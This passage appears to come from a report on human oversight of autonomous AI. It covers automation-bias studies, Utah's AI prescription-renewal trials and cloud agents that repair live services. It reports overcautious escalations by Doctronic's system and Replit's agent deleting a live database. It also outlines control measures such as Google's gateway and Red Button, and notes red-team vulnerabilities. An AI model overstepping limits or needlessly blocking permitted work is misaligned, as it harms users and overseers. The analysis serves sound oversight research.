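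These physicians had already committed to an answer, which gave them an advantage over a doctor who countersigns a finished proposal. In an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms while seeing a rating supposedly suggested by AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which encouraged trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The researchers had invented the AI, so the results show how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how any real product performs.

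Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They then diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Those who received the original recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points across all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss there was about 28 points. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

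The task that most resembles approving an agent's actions comes from pharmacy. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 pharmacists compared photographs of filled prescriptions with reference pictures. Without AI, they rejected 81.2% of the wrongly filled prescriptions. When an AI wrongly approved the drug, pharmacists who saw only its verdict rejected 76.7%, and those who also saw how certain it was rejected 83.3%. The comparison between these two groups is much weaker than the percentages suggest, because each group had 15 pharmacists who each saw only two such cases, so the difference is between 23 and 25 rejections out of 30.

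The result without AI may be more useful. Pharmacists missed almost a fifth of the wrong drugs in a simple comparison of two pictures, even though about a quarter of the prescriptions were wrong. In real pharmacies, dispensing errors occur in only about 1.5% of prescriptions, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The pharmacists also rejected 5.4% of the correct drugs. At that rate, the reviewers in the worked example would block about five harmless actions a day.

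*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined how time pressure affects medical experts who use AI advice to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This figure understates the risk from a wrong recommendation, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right. Time pressure didn't change how often correct judgements were overturned, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

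Results from everyday clinical work are more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also reports that omissions are particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't on the page. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one AI draft described procedures that nobody had performed. Five of six physicians removed them, but the least experienced did not.

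Clinicians don't simply pass on everything an AI produces. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that they edited nearly all AI-drafted replies to patients before sending them, although an edit for length or tone doesn't prove that anyone checked the facts. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments, as their notes were almost indistinguishable from those of physicians who hadn't used it. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison didn't test whether physicians would catch a wrong assessment.

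The reviewer may also perform worse than the system. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials in which physicians working with AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone. If that holds for a given task, a doctor who checks every answer may change some that were right. The reason to have a reviewer is then to catch errors that a doctor is better placed to see, such as underestimating the illness of a patient who looks worse than the record suggests, so the review should concentrate on those.

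### Keeping review from becoming rubber-stamping

Reviewers in most of these studies caught a good share of the errors, so the evidence doesn't support some critics' sweeping conclusion that human oversight mainly gives an organisation somebody to blame. But an organisation that hasn't measured its own reviewers doesn't know whether they catch 35% or 90% of errors, and the worked example shows how much the catch rate matters.

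**Planted errors** are the most direct way to find out how many mistakes reviewers catch. The organisation slips known mistakes into the queue, counts how many the reviewers catch, and blocks the rest before they take effect. Airports do this by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of luggage. A precise estimate requires many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 14 out of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, whereas 70 out of 100 narrows the range to between about 60% and 79%. The trial in Pakistan used the same technique to measure reliance on AI. No controlled trial seems to have tested whether planting errors regularly also keeps clinicians alert.

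**Measuring disagreement** takes less work because it uses records the organisation already has. In the worked example, a reviewer with a 70% catch rate should reject five or six harmful actions a day, so one who approves everything for a week almost certainly isn't reading what they approve. Disagreement across a whole trial is harder to interpret. The high agreement between physicians and the AI in Utah could mean that the system is good, that the physicians are deferring to it, or both. Asking reviewers to record their own decision before they see the system's would help to separate these explanations, but it takes longer, so it suits a sample better than the full queue. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial in which physicians' diagnoses improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, so asking the physician first need not sacrifice the benefit of the AI.

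Sorting cases before human review leaves people with **fewer but harder cases**, and one trial supports the related idea of showing people how reliable the AI's advice is likely to be. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with help from ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained serious deliberate errors in three. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy score and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three AI models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two aids together, so it can't show which of them helped. A traffic light could also do harm if all three models missed the same error, because it would then show green for a wrong answer.

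Written explanations have worked less well. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

**Rotation**, in which reviewers regularly work without AI, is meant to preserve the skills they need. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that extended use of AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires, so "oversight degrades the overseer". They want developers to treat reviewers' needs as seriously as the agent's capabilities. They don't test whether rotation prevents the decline. The idea is plausible, since people generally get worse at what they stop practising, but rotation takes up some of the time that the agent was supposed to save. A hospital could find out whether it needs rotation by testing its reviewers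 on a set of cases without AI before deployment and every six months afterwards. If their scores fell, it would have a reason to give them more unaided work before relying on them to catch the system's mistakes.

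## Healthcare in practice: AI that prescribes in Utah

American health systems in 2026 use AI widely for administrative work but rarely let it make clinical decisions alone. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, lists uses that already help when done well, such as taking notes during a visit, answering clinical questions from published evidence, and drafting and coding paperwork. A clinician can correct a bad note before anyone acts on it, but may not catch a wrongly renewed prescription in time, because the patient could take the drug the same evening.

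The law also holds health systems back. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that, technically, neither state nor federal law lets an AI program handle prescriptions. Utah's agreements waive only state rules, and each covers one company. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes the Doctronic trial as the first known American effort to rely solely on AI for renewals, although doctors approved every renewal at first. Doctronic is a start-up that deals directly with patients, but Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* mentions future pilots at two hospital systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health.

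### What Doctronic's system may do

Doctronic and the state signed their agreement in October 2025, and Becker's Hospital Review reports that the programme began in December. The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a new drug or change a dose. The agreement, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has published, sets out these steps:

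1. The patient proves their identity through an outside verification company and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system checks that the names match, then looks the patient up in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.
3. It asks what the drug is for, whether it still works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
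4. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal or escalates the case.
5. The pharmacist receives the renewal with a label saying that it came from an AI system, and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

The third step depends heavily on what the patient knows. Someone whose kidney function has slowly declined since their last blood test can answer every question honestly and still receive a dose that is now too high.

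The signed list contains 192 drugs, including asthma inhalers, antidepressants and blood thinners, but no controlled substances. The state has since reduced the list to 190 by removing butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. Ibuprofen, naproxen and several other painkillers are on the list, although Becker's Hospital Review reported in January that the trial excluded pain-management drugs. The same article gave the total as 190, but the list was still slightly longer at the time.

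### When the doctors step back

The agreement divides the trial into three phases. In phase one, covering the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, covering the next 1,000, the system sends renewals itself and a doctor reviews every decision afterwards. In phase three, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

These case counts are the only exact thresholds in Doctronic's published agreement. The agreement names several measures for leaving phase one, including how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no pass mark for any of them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a tool ordinarily has to reach a numeric agreement rate before it moves to lighter monitoring. Under Doctronic's agreement, the officials who approve the move decide whether the system is ready.

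Since signing the agreement, the state has changed how it counts renewals. Each group of drugs now advances separately, after 250 renewals within that group. Becker's Hospital Review had already described the threshold this way in January, which conflicted with the signed agreement but matches the later version. If the groups are the nine classes on the drug list, the whole list needs 2,250 reviewed renewals to leave phase one.

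Separate counts are an improvement, but the class that contains the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban also contains aspirin, so a class could reach 250 mostly through renewals of its safer drugs. The new rule also counts prescriptions, while the signed agreement counted patients. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If each patient renews three drugs, 250 renewals cover only about 83 people.

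Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check 10% of cases in phase two. The agreement is stricter, since it requires a doctor to review every decision for those 1,000 patients.

About seven months in, the trial was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare. In October 2026, the state's FAQ still listed the office's approval as a requirement for moving to phase two. The initial 12-month term ended that month, and the office says any continuation requires a decision.

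### Reporting and liability

Doctronic sends the state a monthly report that includes how many renewals its system accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints. It must also report any adverse health outcome from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware", but the agreement sets no deadline for doing so.

Doctronic may not hear about many of the problems that follow a renewal. A patient who starts bleeding on a blood thinner goes to a hospital, not to the company that renewed the prescription. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the doctor who originally prescribed the drug gets no alert about the renewal, and that Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their doctors. The company does send its renewals to Surescripts, where doctors can look them up.

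Every renewal carries the name of a licensed doctor, and patients keep their right to sue. However, the licensing division has agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, if the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. The state's FAQ says the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with this agreement.

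Doctronic tried to limit its liability further through its terms of service, which excluded liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A renewal costs $4, so the cap would have been $200 for most patients. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, officials proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The proposal partly addresses a criticism by Michelle Mello, the health-law scholar who warned of scope creep. TechTarget reports that she found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures a patient.

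### Results from the first five months

The state published results from the first five months in May. The percentages that TechTarget reports work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

| What the system did | What the doctor thought | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (72%) | Agreed (91%) | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information (9%) | 65 |
| Escalated (28%) | Agreed (69%) | 193 |
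| Escalated | Found it overcautious (31%) | 87 |

A second doctor then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned and thought most could go ahead. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals, which leaves about 22 per 1,000 requests that neither approved. The 97% figure is somewhat favorable to the system because the second doctor reviewed only the renewals the first had questioned. A second review of the other 655 would probably have raised some objections too.

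Doctors can disagree with the system even when its decision is unlikely to cause harm. For example, a doctor may want a recent blood test before renewing a cholesterol drug, though most patients would come to no harm without it. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its status page that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and that Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". According to the State of Utah's slides, clinicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other.

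The doctors' agreement doesn't rule out harm either. They judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If that information left out a fainting spell, they would have had no reason to object. Automation bias could also have led them to approve renewals they should have questioned.

The 87 overcautious escalations take up doctors' time and make patients wait, but they don't result in anyone getting the wrong drug. The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. That would be reasonable if the escalations are unnecessary, though the tuned system would need testing again.

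Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases behind these percentages, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If doctors reviewed 100 recommended renewals, the true agreement rate could lie between about 84% and 95%. With 1,000, the range would narrow to 89% to 93%. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews, although the state has since started an independent evaluation.

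Doctronic relied on a much higher figure in its application to the state. In a study that both founders co-wrote, the system's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That result is weak evidence about renewals, because treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another 90 days.

### The dispute over the trial

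On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the trial to be suspended immediately. Its members wrote that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if needed, and check for side effects and interactions. They warned that without this, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live.

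The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor still reviewed every renewal, so the trial already met the standard of care. They said several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and they invited the board to review the data with them. They also rejected the board's suggestion that financial motives had overridden safety, saying the state had no interest in any company's financial outcome. The title of the department's launch announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, probably weakened its case.

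The state had good reason not to suspend phase one, because doctors could stop a bad renewal and the trial was producing evidence. But in its reply, the state said little about how good the results must be before doctors stop approving renewals in advance, which is when the board's clinical objection would matter most. The board was right that it should have been consulted. Doctronic had presented the trial in its proposal as a chance for the medical board to learn, so it made little sense to let the members find out afterwards. The state has since set up a joint working group with them.

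Writing for the American College of Physicians, Carney and Tipton urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows that such renewals are safe and effective. This demand is more specific than suspension, and better, because it lets phase one continue and applies to the step that increases the risk. It would also prevent the state from relying only on reviews by Doctronic's own doctors.

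#### How much the system needs to know

Critics also objected that the system works without a patient's full medical record. Surescripts mainly shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. A full record may also contain test results, new diagnoses and hospital letters, so it could show that a hospital stopped a drug last month even though the prescription is still active.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered three options in its May memorandum: requiring either access to the record or a free telehealth appointment, requiring Doctronic only to recommend these and note why a patient declines, or changing nothing. It recommended the second, arguing mainly that ordinary care often does no better. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met, busy clinics approve refills in batches, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense some emergency refills from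 the pharmacy's own records.

The office concedes that this comparison is "not a complete defense". An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. The office also admits that missing information matters most in treating chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's system does.

The office concedes this but gives weak reasons for not requiring the record. It says the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which a full record would matter most. But the list includes metformin and statins, and the memorandum itself names kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins. The office also relies on doctors reviewing every renewal beforehand, which ends in phase two.

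It also raises a concern about patients without a regular doctor, an estimated 22.1% of Utah adults. Under the strictest option, however, these patients could take the free appointment instead, so the requirement would have shut out only people who had no accessible record and also refused the appointment. Some would have refused, and wider access to care has value, but the loss of access would have been smaller than the 22.1% estimate suggests.

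The memorandum is more convincing on individual drugs. It proposes that the system ask patients about signs of bleeding, new interacting drugs and planned operations before each renewal of the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel. Any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. Patients would start with a 30-day supply, see a doctor at about day 90, and need current laboratory results on file. The system could not renew short tapering courses of steroids, and patients on long-term prednisone would see a doctor at day 60 and every three months after that. These rules directly address the board's worry that patients might keep taking a drug without anyone reassessing them.

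#### The AMA, the FDA and the widening of the trial

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, has said using AI without a physician's input poses serious risks. According to Becker's Hospital Review, one concern is that people with substance use disorders could manipulate an automated system to get drugs. The ban on controlled substances removes much of that risk, but the original list included butalbital, which can cause dependence. An outside team that attacked the system also found potential vulnerabilities. The state says the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users, but this assurance applies less to users who try to deceive the system.

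The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has stayed out of the dispute. In January it declined to comment and said the matter fell outside its purview, and by July it had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the agency, said it might leave the matter to the states, as it has with medical marijuana, or later decide that such systems need its authorisation. Utah can't waive federal law, so companies have no guarantee that the FDA will stay out.

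*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, credits the trial with "meaningful safeguards", including the review of the first 250 patients. Mello's warning about scope creep, from her commentary in that journal, concerns what happens after those safeguards have served their purpose. So far the state has narrowed the trial by removing two drugs and counting each group separately. But Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that he hopes to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes, once the system has proved safe. Under the agreement, the office's director can amend the plan in writing after consulting the licensing division. The agreement does not require a newly added drug to go through the first phase, though the newer rule would if each new kind of drug formed its own group.

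### What changed in the later trials

Utah's next agreements set numerical pass marks. Legion Health's system renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants, but not benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must refer a patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires an agreement rate with doctors of more than 98% on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

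On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a trial in which AI goes beyond renewing doctors' prescriptions. Patients scan their faces and enter their medical history, and the system diagnoses acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. It is not allowed to prescribe pills or to treat minors, pregnant patients or people with severe acne.

| Trial | Doctors check beforehand | Doctors check every case afterwards | Later checks | Pass mark for the first stage |
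|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 renewals per drug group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | None in the signed agreement |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | More than 98% agreement |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10% a month | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |

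Nolla's patient numbers come from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's chief medical adviser says the second stage has about 500 patients, but he may have been counting both stages. A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that requires the system to refuse or hand over the case.

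Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would be below both of the newer pass marks. Its 97% rate, which counts a second doctor's approval, would meet Nolla's but not Legion's. The comparison is rough because the trials may calculate agreement differently.

The state also changed who reviews the prescriptions. In the first stage, two Utah-licensed doctors independently review each of Nolla's prescriptions. HealthDay reports that Nolla was the first company to meet the licensing board before approval, and that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Outside evaluators will vet new proposals on clinical and technical grounds. These changes address the main weakness of the Doctronic data, which is that the company's own doctors did the reviews.

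Nolla must report serious adverse events within 24 hours. Such a report pauses the autonomous part of the trial and brings back full review. Doctronic's signed agreement has no equivalent rule. The state can cancel Doctronic's trial at any time, but an official would first have to notice a problem and decide to act.

Two further agreements require regulators' written approval before any reduction in supervision. One covers August AI's system, which renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions, and the other covers Expect Fitness, which offers virtual pelvic-floor therapy to women. Written approval records who allowed the change, but regulators still need good evidence to base their decision on.

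### Whether the thresholds could detect rare harms

The table applies the 3/n rule to these trials and shows how likely each would be to include at least one case of a harm that affects one patient in 5,000.

| Point in the trial | Cases reviewed | Upper bound after no serious errors | Chance of including a 1-in-5,000 harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, after stage one | 100 | 3% | 2% |
| Doctronic or Legion, after phase one | 250 | 1.2% | 5% |
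| Nolla, after stage two | 500 | 0.6% | 10% |
| Doctronic or Legion, after phase two | 1,250 | 0.24% | 22% |

None of these trials would be likely to detect such a harm before doctors stopped checking every case. At 2,000 renewals a day, it would affect one patient every two and a half days.

A system can meet the pass marks and still make serious mistakes. Legion can have four disagreements in its first 250 requests and still exceed 98% agreement, even if one of the four would have put a patient in hospital. Nolla's rule against missed hard stops is better because it treats the most serious mistakes separately, but it covers only dangers that somebody thought to list.

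Monthly sampling is weaker still. Suppose a system makes 5,000 renewals a month and one of them causes serious harm. A random 10% sample would include a harmful renewal about once every ten months. If reviewers recognised 70% of the harmful renewals they saw, they would find one about every 14 months. Sampling more renewals of the riskiest drugs and fewer of vitamins would help, and so would investigating every complaint.

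Reviewing a larger sample of records would still miss late harm, such as bleeding three weeks after a renewal that looked sound. Finding such cases requires following patients after the renewal. Doctronic could contact everyone after a month and alert the original prescriber, and the state could compare hospital admissions with those of similar patients whose own doctors renewed the same drug. The signed agreement doesn't require this comparison, so even a complete count of injuries wouldn't show whether the system did better or worse than ordinary care.

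The small numbers are easier to defend for Nolla, because the most likely side effects of its creams are redness, dryness and peeling. Its patients also check in every week, so the company should hear about most problems soon. For blood thinners, 250 renewals are far too few to justify removing the doctor's approval. The state's May proposal for a doctor's visit at day 90 is a better safeguard, because the doctor sees the patient after the drug has had time to cause harm.

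## Cloud infrastructure in practice: agents that repair live services

Autonomous repair of cloud services is easier to test than autonomous prescribing, because engineers usually learn within minutes whether a repair has worked, whereas the harm from a wrong prescription may take weeks to appear. But a bad repair can cut off millions of users in those minutes.

*AI in SRE*, a 2026 Google paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how the company is giving agents the job of repairing live services. SRE stands for *site reliability engineering*, the work of keeping large services running. The paper reports Google's own results and doesn't include the data behind them.

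### From alert to repair

An incident usually starts with an alert, for example that a service is failing to answer an unusually high number of requests. At Google, a group of agents called AI Alert receives the alert before any engineer does. The agents have about two minutes to collect recent changes, similar past incidents and possible causes. They can read data but not change anything.

Another agent, AI Operator, can use this material to investigate several explanations at once. If it finds a likely cause, it selects a repair, such as adding capacity or moving traffic elsewhere. If it finds no likely cause, or the incident falls outside its limits, it hands the case to an engineer with a record of everything it has tried. The immediate aim is *mitigation*, ending the harm to users even if the underlying fault remains.

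The first repair may fail. In an example from Google Cloud, an engineer working with an AI tool restarts a failing program, but the restart doesn't fix it. The tool then finds that every other program in the same cluster of machines is healthy, so the fault is probably in the program or its settings. An agent that had traced the fault to the cluster might have moved everything out of it needlessly.

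A wrong repair can spread when an agent moves traffic. Suppose five clusters share a service's traffic equally and each is running at 70% of its capacity. If an agent takes one out of use, the other four rise to 87.5%, which they can handle. At a busy hour, when each is already at 85%, the same action pushes the other four to 106%. They start to fail, and if the agent responds by removing another, the load on the remaining three rises to 142% of their capacity.

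An agent can repeat a mistake within seconds, and copies of the agent can make it in many services at once, whereas an engineer would probably notice the first mistake before repeating it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues list such cascading failures among the main risks of using AI in live operations.

### Google's five autonomy levels

| Level | What the software does | What people do | What Google requires to reach it |
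|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Monitors at most | Investigate, approve and act | Nothing |
| L1, assisted | Monitors and investigates | Approve and carry out every repair | Suitable tools exist and engineers use them |
| L2, partial | Also carries out repairs | Approve each plan beforehand | Confidence that it proposes correct actions, and a safe way to carry them out |
| L3, high | Also approves its own repairs in well-defined situations | Handle new kinds of incident | High precision and reliability, with strong safety controls |
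| L4, full | Also plans several steps, watches the effects and changes course | Nothing during the incident | Ability to manage complex, changing incidents from start to finish |

AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents, so its level depends on the task, as a trainee doctor's does.

Google considers the step from L2 to L3 critical because at L3 nobody approves repairs in advance. An agent moves to L3 only for specific kinds of incident, and only after "sustained, statistically significant success rates" against cases that experts have verified. The paper gives no pass mark or minimum number of incidents. By the 3/n rule, showing that fewer than one repair in 1,000 is seriously wrong would take about 3,000 repairs without a serious error. AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but they are of many different kinds, and a good record of restarting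 programs is little evidence that an agent can move traffic well.

ExxonMobil grades a system's capabilities separately from its permissions, while Google's scale mixes the two. On Google's scale, the step to L3 depends mostly on trust and safety controls, but the main condition for L4 is the ability to manage complex incidents. An agent may have that ability and still act dangerously, so its success rate matters at least as much at L4.

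### Draining a cluster, step by step

Google doesn't report a single incident from beginning to end, but the paper describes the parts of one. If a cluster develops a fault, they would fit together roughly like this:

1. AI Operator traces the errors to the cluster and proposes *draining* it. This means removing it from the load balancer, the system that distributes requests, so that users' traffic goes elsewhere.
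2. AI Operator sends the proposal to an execution gateway called Actus, since it can't drain the cluster itself. Actus turns the proposal into an exact plan, using only tools on an approved list.
3. The gateway checks that the other clusters have enough spare capacity and that the drain stays within a global limit on such actions.
4. It does a *dry run*, which predicts what the plan would change without changing anything.
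5. It confirms that the plan addresses an open incident and looks for other actions in progress that might conflict with it.
6. It scores the risk under current conditions, such as the time of day, other incidents, releases in progress, and how much of its permitted failure the service has already used up.
7. If the risk is acceptable, the gateway drains the cluster. If the score is high or the live systems are behaving abnormally, it lowers the request from L3 to L2 and asks an engineer to approve it.
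8. The gateway checks whether the drain succeeded. AI Operator waits a set time for the alert to clear, and investigates again if it doesn't.

Step 5's search for conflicting actions prevents a mistake that the capacity check could miss. With five clusters at 70% of capacity, draining any one of them leaves the rest at 87.5%, so two agents could each propose a drain that looks safe. If both drains went ahead, the load on the remaining three clusters would be 117% of their capacity.

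The paper also calls the gateway an "Actuation Agent", which is confusing because its safety checks follow fixed rules. The capacity check and the global limits apply to people as well as agents, which seems right because an overloaded cluster fails the same way whoever overloaded it.

Automatically lowering the agent's authority has a clear advantage over granting a fixed level, because a drain that was safe at 3 a.m. may be dangerous at noon, and the gateway can detect the difference. During a large outage, though, many requests will become risky at once, and engineers will have to review them when they are busiest. Reviewing forty requests at three minutes each would take one engineer two hours. Google doesn't say how often the gateway lowers the agent's authority for a request, or how often engineers then reject the request.

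Engineers also have a "Red Button", a set of emergency controls that can pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 authority everywhere. Withdrawing L3 authority is the mildest option, because agents can still investigate and propose repairs while people make the decisions. Pausing actions midway is riskier because it could leave a cluster half drained.

These controls rely on engineers who can still repair a service themselves. Papapanagiotou and colleagues, however, call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills artificially. They want engineers to design safety limits and curate test data instead. That division of work makes sense for routine repairs, but the gateway sends people the risky cases and the Red Button sends them everything. Engineers would therefore handle the hardest incidents after months of little practice. Mitchell and colleagues raised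 the same concern about human oversight in general.

### Comparing the agent with past incidents

Google tests its repair agents every night on recent real incidents. Software first uses chat messages, notes and typed commands to reconstruct what the engineers did. The resulting answers have three grades. Bronze answers come from automatic labelling, Silver answers come from software that Google calibrates against expert judgements, and human experts have verified the Gold answers.

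The grades matter because wrong reference answers distort an agent's score. If 10% of the Bronze answers are wrong, an agent that is always right will score about 90%. An agent that makes the same mistakes as the labelling software will score too high, which is more dangerous. Google therefore has experts review a varied sample of incidents.

A language model grades the agent's reasoning and tool use, and a fixed automated check grades the final repair, accepting only an exact match. If the correct repair was to return one program to a particular earlier version, the agent has to name both the program and the version.

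The program measures *precision*, the share of the agent's proposed repairs that are correct, and *recall*, the share of the needed repairs that it finds. Precision matters more for L3 because an agent with low precision makes wrong changes to live services, while one with low recall hands many incidents to engineers, which takes up their time.

Google collects Gold answers when an engineer reports that an incident is under control. The system suggests a description of the repair, which the engineer accepts, changes or rejects. This saves tedious work, but an engineer who has just spent three hours on an outage may accept a slightly wrong description, which then becomes part of the standard for judging agents. Having a second expert label some incidents without seeing the suggestion would show how often this happens.

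The answers also record what engineers did, which isn't always the best repair. If the agent finds a better one, exact-match scoring counts it as a failure. This understates the agent's ability, which is safer than overstating it.

### What the published figures measure

When Google gave engineers an AI-generated hypothesis about the cause of an incident, the average time to mitigation fell by 10%. Google's investigation dashboards, which gather the relevant evidence on one screen, cut mitigation time by about 44% for the incidents they support.

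The evidence for the 10% figure is stronger, because Google ran an A/B test comparing incidents with and without the hypotheses. The paper doesn't describe the comparison behind the 44%, and the supported incidents may have been easier to speed up. In both cases an engineer still decided on the repair, so neither figure measures how well an agent does alone. The paper gives no success rate, time saved or count of harmful repairs for AI Operator.

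*How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (AbdulAziz, 2026), published by Microsoft, reports that the agent handled more than 35,000 incidents autonomously on the company's own services in nine months. One product group, Azure App Service, cut its time to mitigation to 3 minutes, compared with an average of 40.5 hours for people working alone.

That would make the agent 810 times faster, but the figure probably reflects the choice of comparison more than the agent's speed. An average of 40.5 hours suggests that some incidents lasted days, and the agent may have handled mostly quick, routine ones. A fair test would compare similar incidents, as Google's A/B test did.

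Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) reports that by August the agent had processed more than 1.5 million incidents, with "up to 50% resolved autonomously without human intervention". If that means half of all incidents, the agent resolved about 750,000, more than 20 times the April figure. The agent's use may have grown quickly, or Microsoft may count "handled" and "resolved" differently. "Up to" could also refer only to the best-performing service. Microsoft doesn't define "resolved" or say how many repairs made things worse, so the figures show that autonomous repair is widely used but not that it is safe.

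Cloud companies also differ in how much authority they give agents by default. In March 2026, Microsoft's documentation listed human approval as the default for responding to incidents. By June, Microsoft had changed the default to autonomous action. Customers can still require approval or restrict individual tools, but those who accept the default skip human approval, which Google considers critical.

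AWS has been more cautious. Its DevOps Agent became able to change customers' systems on 25 August 2026, and the feature is off by default, according to AWS's *What's new* (2026). *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026) describes a test of the agent on two staged faults. The agent restored a missing network route after Takayama approved the change. It couldn't restore a missing firewall rule, because that operation wasn't on AWS's list.

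Each approval gives the agent temporary credentials for that operation only. The agent refuses to delete resources such as servers and databases even with the operator's approval, so the operator has to delete them. These restrictions lose some of the speed that makes agents attractive, and they mean that AWS can't yet provide evidence about unsupervised repairs. In its best-known customer example, the agent found the cause of an incident at a university, which was resolved in 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours.

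### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, during a publicised trial, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* used this trial as an example. The agent was building software rather than repairing a service, but it had the same power to change live data as a repair agent.

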